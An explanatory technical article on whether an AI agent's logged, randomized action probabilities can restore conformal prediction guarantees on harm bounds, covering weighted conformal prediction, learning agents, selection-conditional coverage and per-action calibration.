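# Can an AI agent's own randomized policy justify conditional uncertainty guarantees?

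## What do conditional guarantees need to know about an agent's choices?

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that put a margin of error around a predictive model's output and guarantee how often that margin will hold. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. Its main appeal is that the guarantee does not depend on the model's quality. It holds for a linear regression or a large neural network, with any number of past cases, and without assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution. A developer can therefore attach a statement such as "the harm from this action will stay below this level 95% of the time" to a system they cannot analyze directly.

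The guarantee holds only if the new case resembles the past cases that set the margin. An AI agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions, can violate this condition because it often uses the predictions that the guarantee covers to choose its actions. If it looks for the action with the lowest predicted harm, it will tend to find actions whose harm the model underestimates. However, many agents choose partly at random, with probabilities that someone could write down. A statistician who has those probabilities may be able to correct for the agent's choices and restore the guarantee.

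### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version of the method is split conformal prediction, described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026). It divides a collection of past cases, each with features X (what one knows beforehand) and an outcome Y, into two halves. One half is used to fit the model, and the other, called the calibration data, is used only to measure how wrong the model tends to be.

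Each calibration case gets a score that grows with the model's error. The usual score is the absolute difference between outcome and prediction, which gives an interval around the prediction. For an upper bound on harm, a natural score is the actual harm minus the predicted harm, which is large only when the model predicted too little harm. The n calibration scores are then sorted in increasing order, and q̂ is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate. The upper bound for a new case is its predicted harm plus q̂.

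With 99 calibration cases and α = 5%, the position is 95, so q̂ is the 95th smallest score. With fewer than 19 cases, the position is past the end of the list, so the method returns an infinite bound.

The proof assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls among the lowest 95 with a probability of 95%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves this in a few lines and adds that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. A bad model makes q̂ large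 and the bound useless, but the bound still holds at the stated rate.

The 95% rate is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the draw of the calibration data, but a developer calibrates once and then uses the same q̂ thousands of times. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) showed that this difference matters little when the data are plentiful and the draws independent. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the failure rate for a given q̂ stays below α + √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For n = 1,000 calibration cases and α = δ = 5%, this bound is 8.9%. More data shrink the excess over α, but not the problem that selection causes.

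### Marginal and conditional coverage

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, meaning that the prediction set C(X) contains the outcome Y with probability at least 1 − α, on average over all cases. Conditional coverage is a stronger requirement that this bound hold within a given context, action or group. The strictest form requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every value x of the features.

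Marginal and conditional coverage can differ widely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient the range within which a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor is right about 95% of patients overall, but could be wrong about every patient under 25 if better results among older patients make up for it. In a similar example from Vovk, a 5% error rate consists of 10% for men and 0% for women. Coverage can be uneven even when there is no real difference between the groups. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) considers two independent, normally distributed quantities, X and Y. The smallest region that holds 90% of the pairs is a disc around the origin. As a prediction band for Y, this disc is too wide at common values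 of X and too narrow at rare ones, and it gives no prediction for values of X beyond its edge.

Exact conditional coverage would solve most of the problem with agents. Angelopoulos and colleagues observe that coverage at every feature value implies coverage under any change in how often those values occur. An agent that prefers some actions to others causes such a change, if the features include the action. A bound with conditional coverage would therefore hold whatever the agent's preferences were, and nobody would need to know them.

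No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions. Vovk proved a version of this result, as did Lei and Wasserman. As Barber and colleagues restate it, if the features vary continuously, so that no single value has positive probability, then any method that guarantees conditional coverage for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, such a method can be no more informative than a procedure that ignores the data and returns the set of all possible outcomes with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise.

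This is because a finite sample cannot rule out a spike of probability at a single point. For any feature value x and any outcome y, we can alter the true distribution slightly so that a case comes out as exactly this pair with a tiny probability ε. Under the altered distribution, a case with features x is certain to have outcome y, so a method that is valid for all distributions must include y in its set at x at least 95% of the time. But a sample of n cases from the altered distribution contains the added pair with probability at most nε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. Samples from the two distributions are therefore almost always indistinguishable, and the method must include y at x under the original distribution too. The same argument applies to every other y, which makes the sets useless. This holds for all distributions with continuous features, including smooth ones with no spikes.

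Every way around the impossibility result has a limitation. If the features take only finitely many values, one can calibrate separately for each value and obtain exact conditional coverage, but this requires enough cases for each. Smoothness assumptions yield conditional coverage only as the sample size goes to infinity. Barber and colleagues show that guaranteeing coverage within every group above a minimum size makes prediction sets almost as large as running the ordinary method at a far stricter level. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still starts from the impossibility result, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several weaker definitions that avoid it in part. One of them requires coverage on average after weighting the cases by a function of their features. This definition is the most promising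 for agents because an agent's preferences amount to such a weighting, so the task becomes finding the weights.

### How selection breaks the guarantee

Suppose an agent is considering twenty plans for some task. All twenty are equally harmful, but the agent can't know this. A model predicts the harm of each plan, and adding a fixed margin to the prediction gives an upper bound. Each bound fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. The agent takes the plan with the lowest predicted harm.

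Since the margin is the same for every plan, the plan with the lowest prediction also has the lowest bound. Since the true harm is also the same, the lowest bound fails whenever any of the twenty fails. All twenty hold with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the bound on the chosen plan fails about 64% of the time. If the agent had picked a plan uniformly at random, the bound would have failed 5% of the time, the stated rate.

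On average, one of the same twenty bounds fails, and in 64% of cases the bound for the plan with the lowest prediction is among the failures. The bounds for the other nineteen plans fail an average of 1.9% of the time. The marginal guarantee is true, but it doesn't help an agent that always chooses the plan with the lowest prediction, because failures are concentrated there. Comparing more plans makes the problem worse. The chosen plan's bound fails 23% of the time with five plans and 99.4% of the time with a hundred.

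The example is extreme because it assumes that the plans are equally harmful and that their bounds fail independently. When the harms are equal, every difference between the predictions is error, so the agent selects on error alone. If the plans differed by much more than the model's typical mistake, the plan with the lowest prediction would usually be less harmful, and the failure rate would move back towards 5%. The failures may also be dependent, because a model that misjudges one plan may misjudge similar plans in the same direction. If all twenty bounds always held or failed together, choosing among them would not raise the failure rate. Sharing a calibration set is enough to create some positive dependence, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove, but with a large calibration set this lowers the 64% only slightly.

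One could also account for the selection in advance by making each bound loose enough that all twenty hold together 95% of the time. Each bound may then fail only 0.26% of the time, and split conformal prediction needs at least 390 calibration cases to return a finite bound at that level, compared with 19 for a 5% failure rate. The developer must also know how many plans the agent will consider, which is difficult if the agent writes its own.

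Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same failure in drug discovery. A laboratory predicts the effect of many compounds and follows up only on those whose predicted effect exceeds a threshold. Among these compounds, the intervals may cover the truth far less often than the stated rate. The remedy is to calibrate only on past cases that the same rule would have picked. This gives selection-conditional coverage, which means that the stated rate holds among the cases the rule picks. The analyst must be able to apply the rule to old cases, and the rule must not depend on the order in which cases arrive. The analyst therefore needs the selection mechanism, which is the full rule that determines which cases or actions come up, including its random part.

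### The agent's policy and the randomized trial

An agent's selection mechanism is its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. In the example, the context is the task, the twenty plans and their predicted harms, and the action is choosing one plan. The action probability, which statisticians call the propensity, is the probability that the acting policy gave, in that context, to the action it took. It is 1/20 for any plan if the agent picks uniformly at random, and 1 if the agent always picks the plan with the lowest predicted harm.

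A guarantee involves two policies. The reference policy produced the calibration data and is often one that its developers already accept as safe. The deployed policy takes the actions that the guarantee is meant to cover. The density ratio is an action's probability under the deployed policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy chose uniformly among twenty plans and the deployed policy always takes the one with the lowest prediction, the ratio is 20 for that plan and 0 for the other nineteen.

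These numbers show which past cases are informative. In a log of 1,000 uniformly random choices, the reference policy will have taken the plan with the lowest prediction about fifty times, and the bound will have failed in about 64% of those cases. The other 950 cases are irrelevant and dilute this evidence against the original margin. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by counting each case in proportion to its density ratio, which widens the margin. The drawback is that the new margin depends on only about fifty of the thousand cases.

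The method fails if the two policies are swapped. If the reference policy always took the plan with the lowest prediction and the deployed policy chose uniformly, the log would contain no outcomes for nineteen of the twenty plans. The density ratio for those plans would be 1/20 divided by zero, and weighting could not make up for the missing outcomes. Overlap rules this out by requiring the reference policy to give positive probability to everything the deployed policy may do. Strict overlap also sets a minimum for that probability, which is 5% when the reference policy is uniform.

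Randomizing an agent's choices does very little by itself to repair a conditional guarantee. For example, a deployed policy might pick the plan with the lowest prediction with probability 81% and each of the other plans with probability 1%. Every plan then has some chance of being chosen, but the original bound still fails 52% of the time. The randomization makes it possible to correct the bound, but doesn't remove the need to do so.

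Tibshirani and colleagues tested this kind of correction outside agent settings, on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases so that some feature values became more common than in the calibration data. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% then covered only 82.2% of outcomes on average, and weighting by the true density ratio raised this to 90.8%. The test was favourable because the researchers had created the shift themselves and knew the ratio exactly. Their theorem requires a known ratio, overlap, and an unchanged distribution of outcomes given the features. For an agent, the last condition means that the environment response, the distribution of outcomes given context and action, must not change between the log and the deployment. The agent does not know this response, but the correction does not require a model of it.

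Randomized trials have the same division between a known choice and an unknown response. In ordinary practice, doctors decide who gets a drug for reasons that the records capture only in part, such as how ill the patient looked or what a colleague suggested. Anyone who later compares treated and untreated patients has to model those decisions and hope the model leaves out nothing important. In a randomized trial, experimenters assign the drug at random, and they know each patient's probability of getting it because they set that probability. This holds even if the probability varies between patients, for example two in three for severe cases and one in two for mild ones. They don't know how patients will respond, and they run the trial to find out.

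An agent that computes a probability for each action and then samples from those probabilities is much like this experimenter. The probabilities exist as numbers before the draw, so nobody has to infer them from the agent's behaviour. But an experimenter chooses probabilities to suit the study and keeps them well away from zero, whereas an agent's probabilities follow from its goals and may be close to zero for most actions. They may also depend on the predictions that the guarantee covers. That dependence is tolerable if the log records the full context along with the probabilities. Probabilities near zero are a more serious problem because they leave almost no cases to learn from.

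Three measures would bring an agent closer to the experimenter's position. Its developers can log the action probability at every choice, so that they can calculate the density ratio from records rather than guess it. They can force exploration by giving every permitted action at least a fixed minimum probability, which ensures strict overlap for any later policy. They can also limit how far the deployed policy diverges from the reference policy, for instance by capping the density ratio. With a uniform reference policy and a cap of 2, the agent in the example could choose the plan with the lowest prediction at most 10% of the time, and the original bound would fail in at most 10% of cases even without correction.

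## Does logging action probabilities make the selection mechanism known?

A log of action probabilities shows how the agent chose its actions but not how the environment responds to them. A conformal bound can still be corrected without knowing that response, because the correction only compares different orderings of the same cases, and the environment contributes the same factor to every ordering. The correction needs little beyond the log if the agent's policy is fixed, but if the agent learns from its own cases, it also needs the action probabilities under orderings that never occurred.

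### Why the environment cancels

Take n calibration cases and one new case, each with a context c, an action a and an outcome y. The reference policy π_ref chose the calibration actions, and the deployed policy π_dep chose the new one. If the cases are independent, the probability of the whole data set is a product with three factors for each case:

P(c) × π(a | c) × P(y | c, a)

The first and third factors belong to the environment, and nobody knows them. The second is the action probability.

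The proof by Tibshirani and colleagues treats the n + 1 cases as known but their order as unknown, so we can't tell which case was new. The probability that case i was the new one equals the total probability of all orderings that put case i last, divided by the total probability of all orderings.

Moving a case to another position changes which policy chose its action. It doesn't change how often its context arises or how the environment responds, provided that both stay the same between the log and the deployment. Every ordering therefore contains the same n + 1 context factors and the same n + 1 outcome factors, and they cancel in the division. For an ordering with case i last, what remains is π_dep for case i multiplied by π_ref for all the others. Dividing by the product of π_ref over all n + 1 cases, which is also common to every ordering, leaves the density ratio

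w_i = π_dep(a_i | c_i) / π_ref(a_i | c_i)

and the probability that case i was the new one is

p_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + w_new).

If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and every case has probability 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary method.

These probabilities serve as weights. Weighted conformal prediction sorts the scores and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest score, until the sum reaches 1 − α. The new case's score lies at or below this point with probability at least 1 − α. The new outcome hasn't happened yet, so the method treats its unknown score as infinite, which can only make the bound looser. The margin q̂ is then the smallest calibration score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. If the calibration cases' weights sum to less than 1 − α, the margin is infinite.

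For each calibration case, the developer needs the probabilities that the reference policy and the deployed policy give to the logged action. The log contains only the first, because the reference policy was the one acting at the time, but the developer can compute the second by running the deployed policy on the old context. For the new case, the developer has to run the reference policy on the new context. So even in this simplest setting, the developer must keep both policies available alongside the log.

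Without logged probabilities, the ratio would have to be estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on their aircraft wing data by training a classifier to tell calibration cases from test cases and converting its output into a ratio. Logistic regression and random forests each gave an average coverage of 91.0%, close to the 90.8% that the true ratio gave. But these data had only five features, and the logistic regression had exactly the right mathematical form. The random forests sometimes gave a case an estimated probability of 1 of belonging to the test set, which implies an infinite ratio, so the researchers had to clip the output. An estimated ratio would be much harder to trust for an agent, whose context may be a long document or a whole code base. Logging avoids this estimate if the logged probabilities are accurate.

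### The new case's own weight

Suppose a developer has 100 logged cases and wants 90% coverage. In every context the agent can take action A or B. The reference policy takes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the deployed policy reverses these probabilities. The density ratio is 1/9 for A and 9 for B.

A typical log contains 90 cases of A and 10 of B, so the ratios sum to 90 × 1/9 + 10 × 9 = 100. If the deployed policy now takes B, the new case adds 9 to the sum and has a weight of 9/109, or 8.3%. The calibration cases have the other 91.7%, which is enough to reach 90%, so the margin is finite.

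Each logged case of B also has a weight of 8.3%, while each case of A has about 0.1%. No more than 10% of the weight may lie above q̂, and the new case already accounts for 8.3%. The remaining 1.7% is enough for 17 cases of A but not for one case of B. The bound therefore allows for the worst error among the ten cases of B. The ordinary method would have taken the 91st smallest of the 100 scores, most of which come from action A and may reveal little about B.

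If the reference policy took B only 2% of the time, the ratio for B would be 0.9/0.02 = 45. A typical log of 100 cases would contain two cases of B, and the ratios would again sum to 100. The new case would have a weight of 45/145, or 31%, leaving only 69% for the calibration cases, so the margin would be infinite. That is sensible, because two cases of B aren't enough to tell how bad the worst tenth of its outcomes might be.

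The same calculation gives a rule for the sample size. Density ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so the ratios in a log of n cases sum to about n. The margin is finite if the new case's weight, w/(n + w), is at most α, which means that

n ≥ w(1 − α)/α.

For 90% coverage, the number of logged cases must be about nine times the ratio, which is 81 cases for a ratio of 9 and 405 for a ratio of 45. For 99% coverage, it must be 99 times the ratio, or 4,455 cases for a ratio of 45. With a ratio of 1 and 95% coverage, the rule gives 19 cases, the minimum for ordinary split conformal prediction.

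The rule describes a typical log, but when B is rare, chance variation in the number of B cases matters. In the first example, a log of 100 cases gives an infinite margin if it has seven or fewer cases of B, which happens about 21% of the time. In the second, a log of 405 cases needs at least nine cases of B for a finite margin, and fewer than half of such logs have that many. A developer would need about 600 cases for a 90% chance of a finite margin.

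A finite margin may still be unstable because it depends on a few heavily weighted cases. The effective sample size measures this as the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted ones. A common approximation is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 12 for the typical 100-case log in the first example and 2.5 in the second. In the wing tests by Tibshirani and colleagues, coverage varied more between trials with weighting than without. The smaller effective sample size explained the extra variation, since the ordinary method's coverage varied by nearly the same amount when they ran it on unshifted data with only that many cases.

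### An agent that learns from its cases

The cancellation so far requires a deployed policy that doesn't depend on the calibration data. Many agents break this condition by learning from the same cases that set the margin. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied one round of such learning in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. In their main example, an engineer measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model on the measurements, and uses it to propose a new protein that should be brighter than any so far. They call this situation feedback covariate shift. The first n cases are independent draws from one distribution, and the next case comes from a new distribution that those cases determine. The environment response stays the same.

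When a policy learns from earlier cases, reordering the cases can change the policy. If case i had come last, the policy would have learned from a set that included the actual new case instead of case i. The numerator of the density ratio must therefore be the probability that a policy trained on that set would have given to case i.

The log doesn't contain this number, as a small example shows. An agent chooses between A and B with equal probability on its first task. On the second task, it repeats that action with probability 0.8 if the first outcome was harmless and 0.2 if it was harmful. The agent takes A, the outcome is harmless, and it then takes B. The log contains 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, whose product is 0.1.

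Suppose that B also turns out to be harmless. In the reverse order, the agent would have taken B first with probability 0.5 and then A with probability 0.2. The product is again 0.1, so the two orders are equally probable and the new case has a weight of 50%. A developer who treated the second policy as fixed, with probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, would have given the new case a weight of only 20%. The correct weight depends on what the agent would have done after a harmless B. The agent never faced that choice, so the developer can find out only by running it on this invented history.

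The weight also depends on the outcome being predicted. If B were harmful, the agent in the reverse order would have switched to A with probability 0.8. The reverse order would then have a probability of 0.4, against 0.1 for the actual order, and the new case's weight would fall to 20%. The new outcome is unknown, so the method has to try each candidate value, compute the weights as if that value were true, and keep the value if its score is not too extreme. With n calibration cases, this means training n + 1 models for every candidate value. Fannjiang and colleagues show that for some simple types of model, n + 1 models are enough in total, because the predictions change linearly with the candidate value.

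Split conformal prediction avoids the retraining if the calibration half never influences the policy either. The deployed policy is then fixed with respect to the calibration cases, so the simple density ratio is correct again. The drawback is that training and calibration each use only part of the data.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on a library of 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with known brightness. They drew between 96 and 384 proteins, fitted a linear model, then picked a new protein with a probability that rose exponentially with its predicted brightness. Over 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue brightness stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But when the agent strongly favoured bright proteins and had few data, many intervals spanned the library's entire range of brightness. Treating the learned policy as fixed mostly gave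 intervals that were wider than necessary, which is the safe direction, but no theorem guarantees this.

The second test used proteins from the shell of a virus that researchers want to use for gene therapy. The dataset had more than eight million measurements, enough to split, and each trial used 10,000 calibration cases. Coverage was again close to 90%, but at the most aggressive setting over 17% of the proposed proteins received an infinite set. By the rule for sample size, a density ratio of roughly 1,100 is enough to produce an infinite set with 10,000 cases. An agent that searches a large space for extreme predictions can easily reach such ratios, so a large log doesn't guarantee useful bounds.

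### Many rounds of learning

Most learning agents learn repeatedly, and each choice affects the data behind all later choices. Nair and Janson (2023) cover this case in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*. At each step, an algorithm observes a context, chooses an action with a probability that may depend on the entire history, and observes an outcome. The probability of the full record is the product of all the action probabilities and all the environment factors. Anyone who has the algorithm can compute the product of the action probabilities for any ordering of the steps. The product of the environment factors cancels if it is the same in every ordering being compared. This is true for prediction if the environment's response doesn't change over time and each context is independent of everything before it.

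The requirement on contexts is a serious restriction for agents. An agent that edits a file or sends a message changes the context of its next action, so a reordered record may describe steps that couldn't have followed one another. In such cases, Nair and Janson allow only reorderings in which each outcome still matches the context after it. Few such reorderings exist unless the environment has few possible states.

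The paper also points out that a whole episode can be treated as a single case. For an agent, an episode could be a complete task, with the entire sequence of steps as one action. The episodes then only need to start independently of each other. But an episode's density ratio is the product of the ratios of its steps, which can grow quickly. If the ratio is 1.5 at each of ten steps, the episode's ratio is about 58, and 90% coverage needs about 520 calibration episodes.

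The number of orderings is a further problem, since even 20 cases have more than two quintillion. Nair and Janson therefore draw a random sample of orderings. For each candidate value of the new outcome, their method weights the sampled orderings and the actual one. If it draws the orderings uniformly, each weight is proportional to the product of the action probabilities. It then adds up the weights of all orderings whose last case looks at least as unusual as the new case, and keeps the candidate if the sum exceeds α. The guarantee holds for any number of sampled orderings, though a small sample tends to give wider sets. The actual ordering always counts towards the sum, so if its weight alone exceeds α, the method can't exclude any candidate and the set is infinite, for much the same reason as in the example with A and B.

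Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) generalize these results in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. They prove that the weighted method reaches its target for any joint distribution of the data that has a density. The weight of case i is the total probability of the orderings that put case i last, divided by the total probability of all orderings. Exchangeability and similar assumptions only make this fraction easier to compute. Without any assumptions, computing it requires the full joint distribution, which nobody has, and a number of evaluations that grows as (n + 1)!.

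For agents, they study multistep feedback covariate shift. The first n cases are independent draws from one distribution, after which each choice may depend on everything that came before. As long as the environment response stays fixed, it cancels here too. Write x_j for the features of the j-th case, including the action. The weight of case i after t choices is then

Σ (orderings with i last) Π_j p(x_j | all earlier cases) / Σ (all orderings) Π_j p(x_j | all earlier cases),

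where each ordering decides which case counts as the first, second and so on. The probabilities p come from the agent's policy after the first n cases, so a developer who can run the policy knows everything that the formula requires.

This formula also shows why the agent must choose at random. Suppose it always picked the top-ranked option from a large set. If the policy were trained on slightly different cases, its top-ranked option would rarely match one of the old cases, so nearly all other orderings would have zero probability. The new case would then carry all the weight. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be useless because the prediction set would be infinite. With only a few possible actions, other orderings may remain possible without randomness, and Nair and Janson report that some of their hypothesis tests still work on data from deterministic algorithms.

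### What the developer has to store and compute

Logging the probabilities of the actions taken is not enough if the agent learns. The developer must also be able to compute the probabilities the policy would have assigned after a different history, which requires the training procedure, the initial state and all the data. The calculation is simpler if the procedure ignores the order of its training cases, as in the experiments by Prinster and colleagues. Neural networks often learn from their data in sequence, in which case the order matters too.

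Splitting the data also helps here. If some cases are used only for calibration, moving them to other positions doesn't change what the agent learned. The developer can then save each version of the policy that made a choice and evaluate it on all the calibration cases without retraining. For a large model, this takes far less computation than retraining, but it still requires storing all those versions.

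The number of orderings is large even when each probability is easy to compute. Since the first n cases are exchangeable, only the assignment of cases to the last t positions matters, which reduces the number of terms from (n + t)! to (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t). With 32 initial cases, there are still about 52 million terms after five choices and about five quadrillion after ten.

Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the d most recent choices. With d = 1, the weight of case i is proportional to the probability that the current policy, trained on all the other cases, would choose it. Using d = 2 multiplies this probability by a sum over all the cases that could have come just before it, and each further step adds another such sum. After five choices with 32 initial cases, d = 2 requires about 1,300 terms. With 16 initial calibration cases, they found that computing the weights took 1.6 milliseconds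 for d = 3, 0.66 seconds for d = 5 and 14 seconds for d = 6.

The approximation loses the exact guarantee because it ignores how earlier choices would have differed in another order. Sampling orderings, as Nair and Janson do, preserves the guarantee but may produce wide sets. Whether a small d is good enough has to be tested empirically.

### Tests on protein design and active learning

Prinster and colleagues tested their approximation in simulations with a target of 90% coverage. In every simulation, the agent chose its next case x with probability proportional to exp(λ·u(x)), where u(x) is the value the agent's model assigns to x. A larger λ makes the agent favour high-value cases more strongly. The researchers could compute every probability exactly.

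The first test used the same library of fluorescent proteins as Fannjiang and colleagues. The agent started with 32 random proteins and made five choices with λ = 8, refitting a linear model to all its data before each one. Over 1,000 random seeds, the researchers compared weights with d = 2 to ordinary conformal prediction and to the one-step method of Fannjiang and colleagues. The d = 2 method kept coverage above 90% at all five steps for both blue and red brightness, while each of the other two fell below the target at some steps. Its intervals were wider than those of the one-step method at the second, third and fourth steps, where the one-step method fell below the target, and about as wide at the other two.

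The second test replaced the linear model with a small neural network and split the data into 32 training and 32 calibration cases. The agent made ten choices with λ = 5, and a coin flip assigned each new case to training or calibration. Over 500 seeds, weights with d = 3 and d = 4 kept coverage at the target for all ten steps, and both simpler methods again fell short of it. The results for d = 3 and d = 4 were almost identical, which suggests choices further back mattered little in this task.

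The simpler methods' coverage tended to get worse when the researchers increased the initial training and calibration sets from 16 cases each to as many as 64. They suggest that a better model lets the agent propose more extreme proteins, which increases the shift. If they're right, developers can't expect the selection problem to shrink as agents become more capable.

The third test was on active learning, in which an agent chooses which cases to have labelled so that its model improves quickly. The agent favoured cases where its model was most uncertain, with λ = 10. It started with 64 training and 16 calibration cases from a deliberately biased sample and made 70 choices. The test used four data sets, on aircraft wing noise, crime rates, medical spending and blog comments, with 350 seeds each. The comparison included adaptive conformal inference, which widens its intervals after misses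 and narrows them after successes. Weights with d = 3 kept coverage at the target on all four data sets, and the other methods did not. The intervals also narrowed as the agent collected more data.

These results are good evidence that a few recent choices can be enough, at least over 70 steps. They are averages over hundreds of repetitions, so they support marginal coverage, not a coverage rate for any particular run or action. The setting was also as favourable as possible, because the agent chose from a finite list with exact probabilities and the relation between features and outcomes never changed.

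The neural network test still sometimes produced infinite intervals, with both the new weights and the one-step method. At the 90% level, a density ratio of about 3.6 is enough to make an interval infinite with 32 calibration cases, and 1.8 is enough with the 16 cases at the start of the active-learning test. In active learning, limiting how strongly the agent could favour any one case removed the infinite intervals without losing coverage, though the agent's model sometimes improved more slowly at first.

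## Which conditional statements does a known random choice support?

The weighting theorems guarantee coverage on average, and the tests by Prinster and colleagues measured the same kind of average. A developer who knows an agent's action probabilities exactly may want to claim more, for example that the bound holds for every type of action. Four claims are easily confused:

- **Coverage on average:** P(bound holds) ≥ 1 − α when the deployed policy chooses the action.
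- **Selection-conditional coverage:** P(bound holds | the rule selected this case) ≥ 1 − α.
- **Coverage within each action or group:** P(bound holds | action a) ≥ 1 − α for every action a, or the same for every group of cases on a list.
- **Coverage at each context and action:** P(bound holds | context c, action a) ≥ 1 − α for every pair.

Exact weights guarantee coverage only on average, not for each action. Suppose the deployed policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. If the bound always holds for A and always fails for B, the developer can truthfully report 90% coverage. Knowing the policy more precisely would not fix this. If the same policy also produced the log, for example, every density ratio is 1 and weighting has no effect.

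Ordinary calibration can produce nearly this split. Suppose the policy takes B 8% of the time, and the model's errors for B are always larger than its errors for A. With 999 calibration cases and a 90% target, the margin is the 900th smallest error. A typical log has about 919 cases of A, so the margin is one of A's errors. The bound then holds about 98% of the time for A and almost never for B, which averages to 90%.

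In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) describe conditional coverage as coverage under a class of shifts in the feature distribution. This allows a range of guarantees between marginal and fully conditional coverage. Weighting by a policy's density ratio gives coverage under only one shift in that class.

Knowing the action probabilities does not help guarantee coverage at each context and action. Once both are fixed, the outcome depends only on how the environment responds. The policy affects only how many logged cases lie nearby, so the impossibility result for conditional coverage still applies when contexts vary continuously.

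### Coverage among selected cases

Many agents generate several candidate actions and carry out only one, so the developer needs a bound that holds for the selected candidate. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives a method for constructing such a bound under almost any selection rule, provided that someone can re-run the rule.

Their method calibrates on past cases that the rule would also have selected. To find them, it swaps the selected case with each calibration case in turn, so that the old case is compared with the other current candidates, and re-runs the rule. It keeps the old case only if the rule selects it in its new position. The kept cases form the reference set, which the method uses to calibrate the margin as usual. If the rule uses past outcomes, the swap also moves the new case's unknown outcome into the calibration data, so the method must repeat the procedure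 for each candidate value of that outcome.

Suppose an agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted harm among twenty, and its log contains 1,000 plans of the same kind as the new ones, with known harms. If an old plan is swapped in for the chosen one, the agent picks it exactly when its predicted harm is below the runner-up's. On average, about 95 old plans pass this test. Their errors show how far the model underestimates harm when its prediction is low enough to win, and a margin based on them fails at most 5% of the time among chosen plans. In about 6% of decisions, though, the runner-up's predicted harm is so low that fewer than 19 old plans pass, and the bound is infinite.

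The proof requires that the rule not depend on the order of the calibration cases, and that the new case be exchangeable with those cases before selection, given the other candidates. The new case, when given its true outcome, is then equally likely to have any rank within the reference set. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most the average of 1/(1 + r), where r is the size of the reference set.

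Jin and Ren remark that one can condition on the randomness of a random rule, which means holding the random draw fixed while re-running the rule. Consider the policy that picks the plan with the lowest prediction with probability 81% and each other plan with probability 1%. An agent can implement it by flipping a coin that comes up heads 80% of the time, taking the plan with the lowest prediction on heads and a uniformly random plan on tails. After heads, the reference set is the same 95 or so plans as before. After tails, the random number picks a position regardless of the predictions, so any old plan put in that position would be selected. The reference set then contains all 1,000 old plans, and the original margin is correct.

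This approach requires the log to contain the random draw itself, because the result of the draw can't be worked out from the action probability alone. The same proof suggests an alternative that needs only probabilities, which is to weight each old case in proportion to the probability that the rule would select it after the swap. A known random choice is therefore enough for selection-conditional coverage, as long as the developer can compute those probabilities for swapped cases as well as for the actual one.

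Selection-conditional coverage is still an average over everything the rule might select. After tails, the agent sometimes happens to pick the plan with the lowest prediction and gives it the original margin. That plan's bound fails about 64% of the time, but the bounds for the other nineteen plans fail so rarely that the average failure rate after tails remains 5%.

The exchangeability condition also excludes many logs. If the reference policy favored some actions over others, the logged actions don't resemble a typical candidate, and the analysis needs density ratios as well as swaps. An agent that learned from the calibration cases in sequence may violate the condition on order.

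The false coverage rate is a weaker criterion and does not replace a conditional guarantee. It is the expected share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the outcome, counting the share as zero when nothing is selected. Jin and Ren point out that with a single candidate, any prediction set with marginal coverage already controls this rate. An agent could accept 5% of proposed actions, have its prediction sets miss the outcome every time it accepts, and still have a false coverage rate of 5%.

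The gap between marginal and selection-conditional coverage can be large in real data. Jin and Ren cite a drug-discovery analysis by Jin and Candès that used prediction sets with a nominal failure rate of 1%. More than 30% of the sets that indicated an active compound were wrong.

### Calibrating each action separately

A developer can get coverage within each action by calibrating separately for each one, using only the logged cases in which the agent took that action. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. A finite bound requires at least 9 cases of each action at 90% coverage, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. With twenty equally common actions, a developer therefore needs at least 380 cases at 95%, and in practice more, because the cases won't be spread evenly.

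Action probabilities help here if the deployed policy takes an action in different contexts than the reference policy did. Suppose the reference policy mostly sent messages to colleagues and the deployed policy mostly sends them to strangers. The mix of contexts in the logged messages doesn't match deployment, so each message needs a weight proportional to its density ratio. If the ratio is the same in every context, the weights within an action are equal and the developer can ignore them.

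Calibrating each action separately prevents one action's errors from determining another action's bound, as the earlier example with 100 logged cases shows. The reference policy took A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the deployed policy reversed these numbers. Separate calibration at 90% sets B's margin at the largest of its ten errors, the same margin that weighting gave. For A, it uses the 82nd smallest of 90 errors. If every error for B is larger than every error for A, the pooled weighted method gives A a much wider margin, equal to the second-largest error for B.

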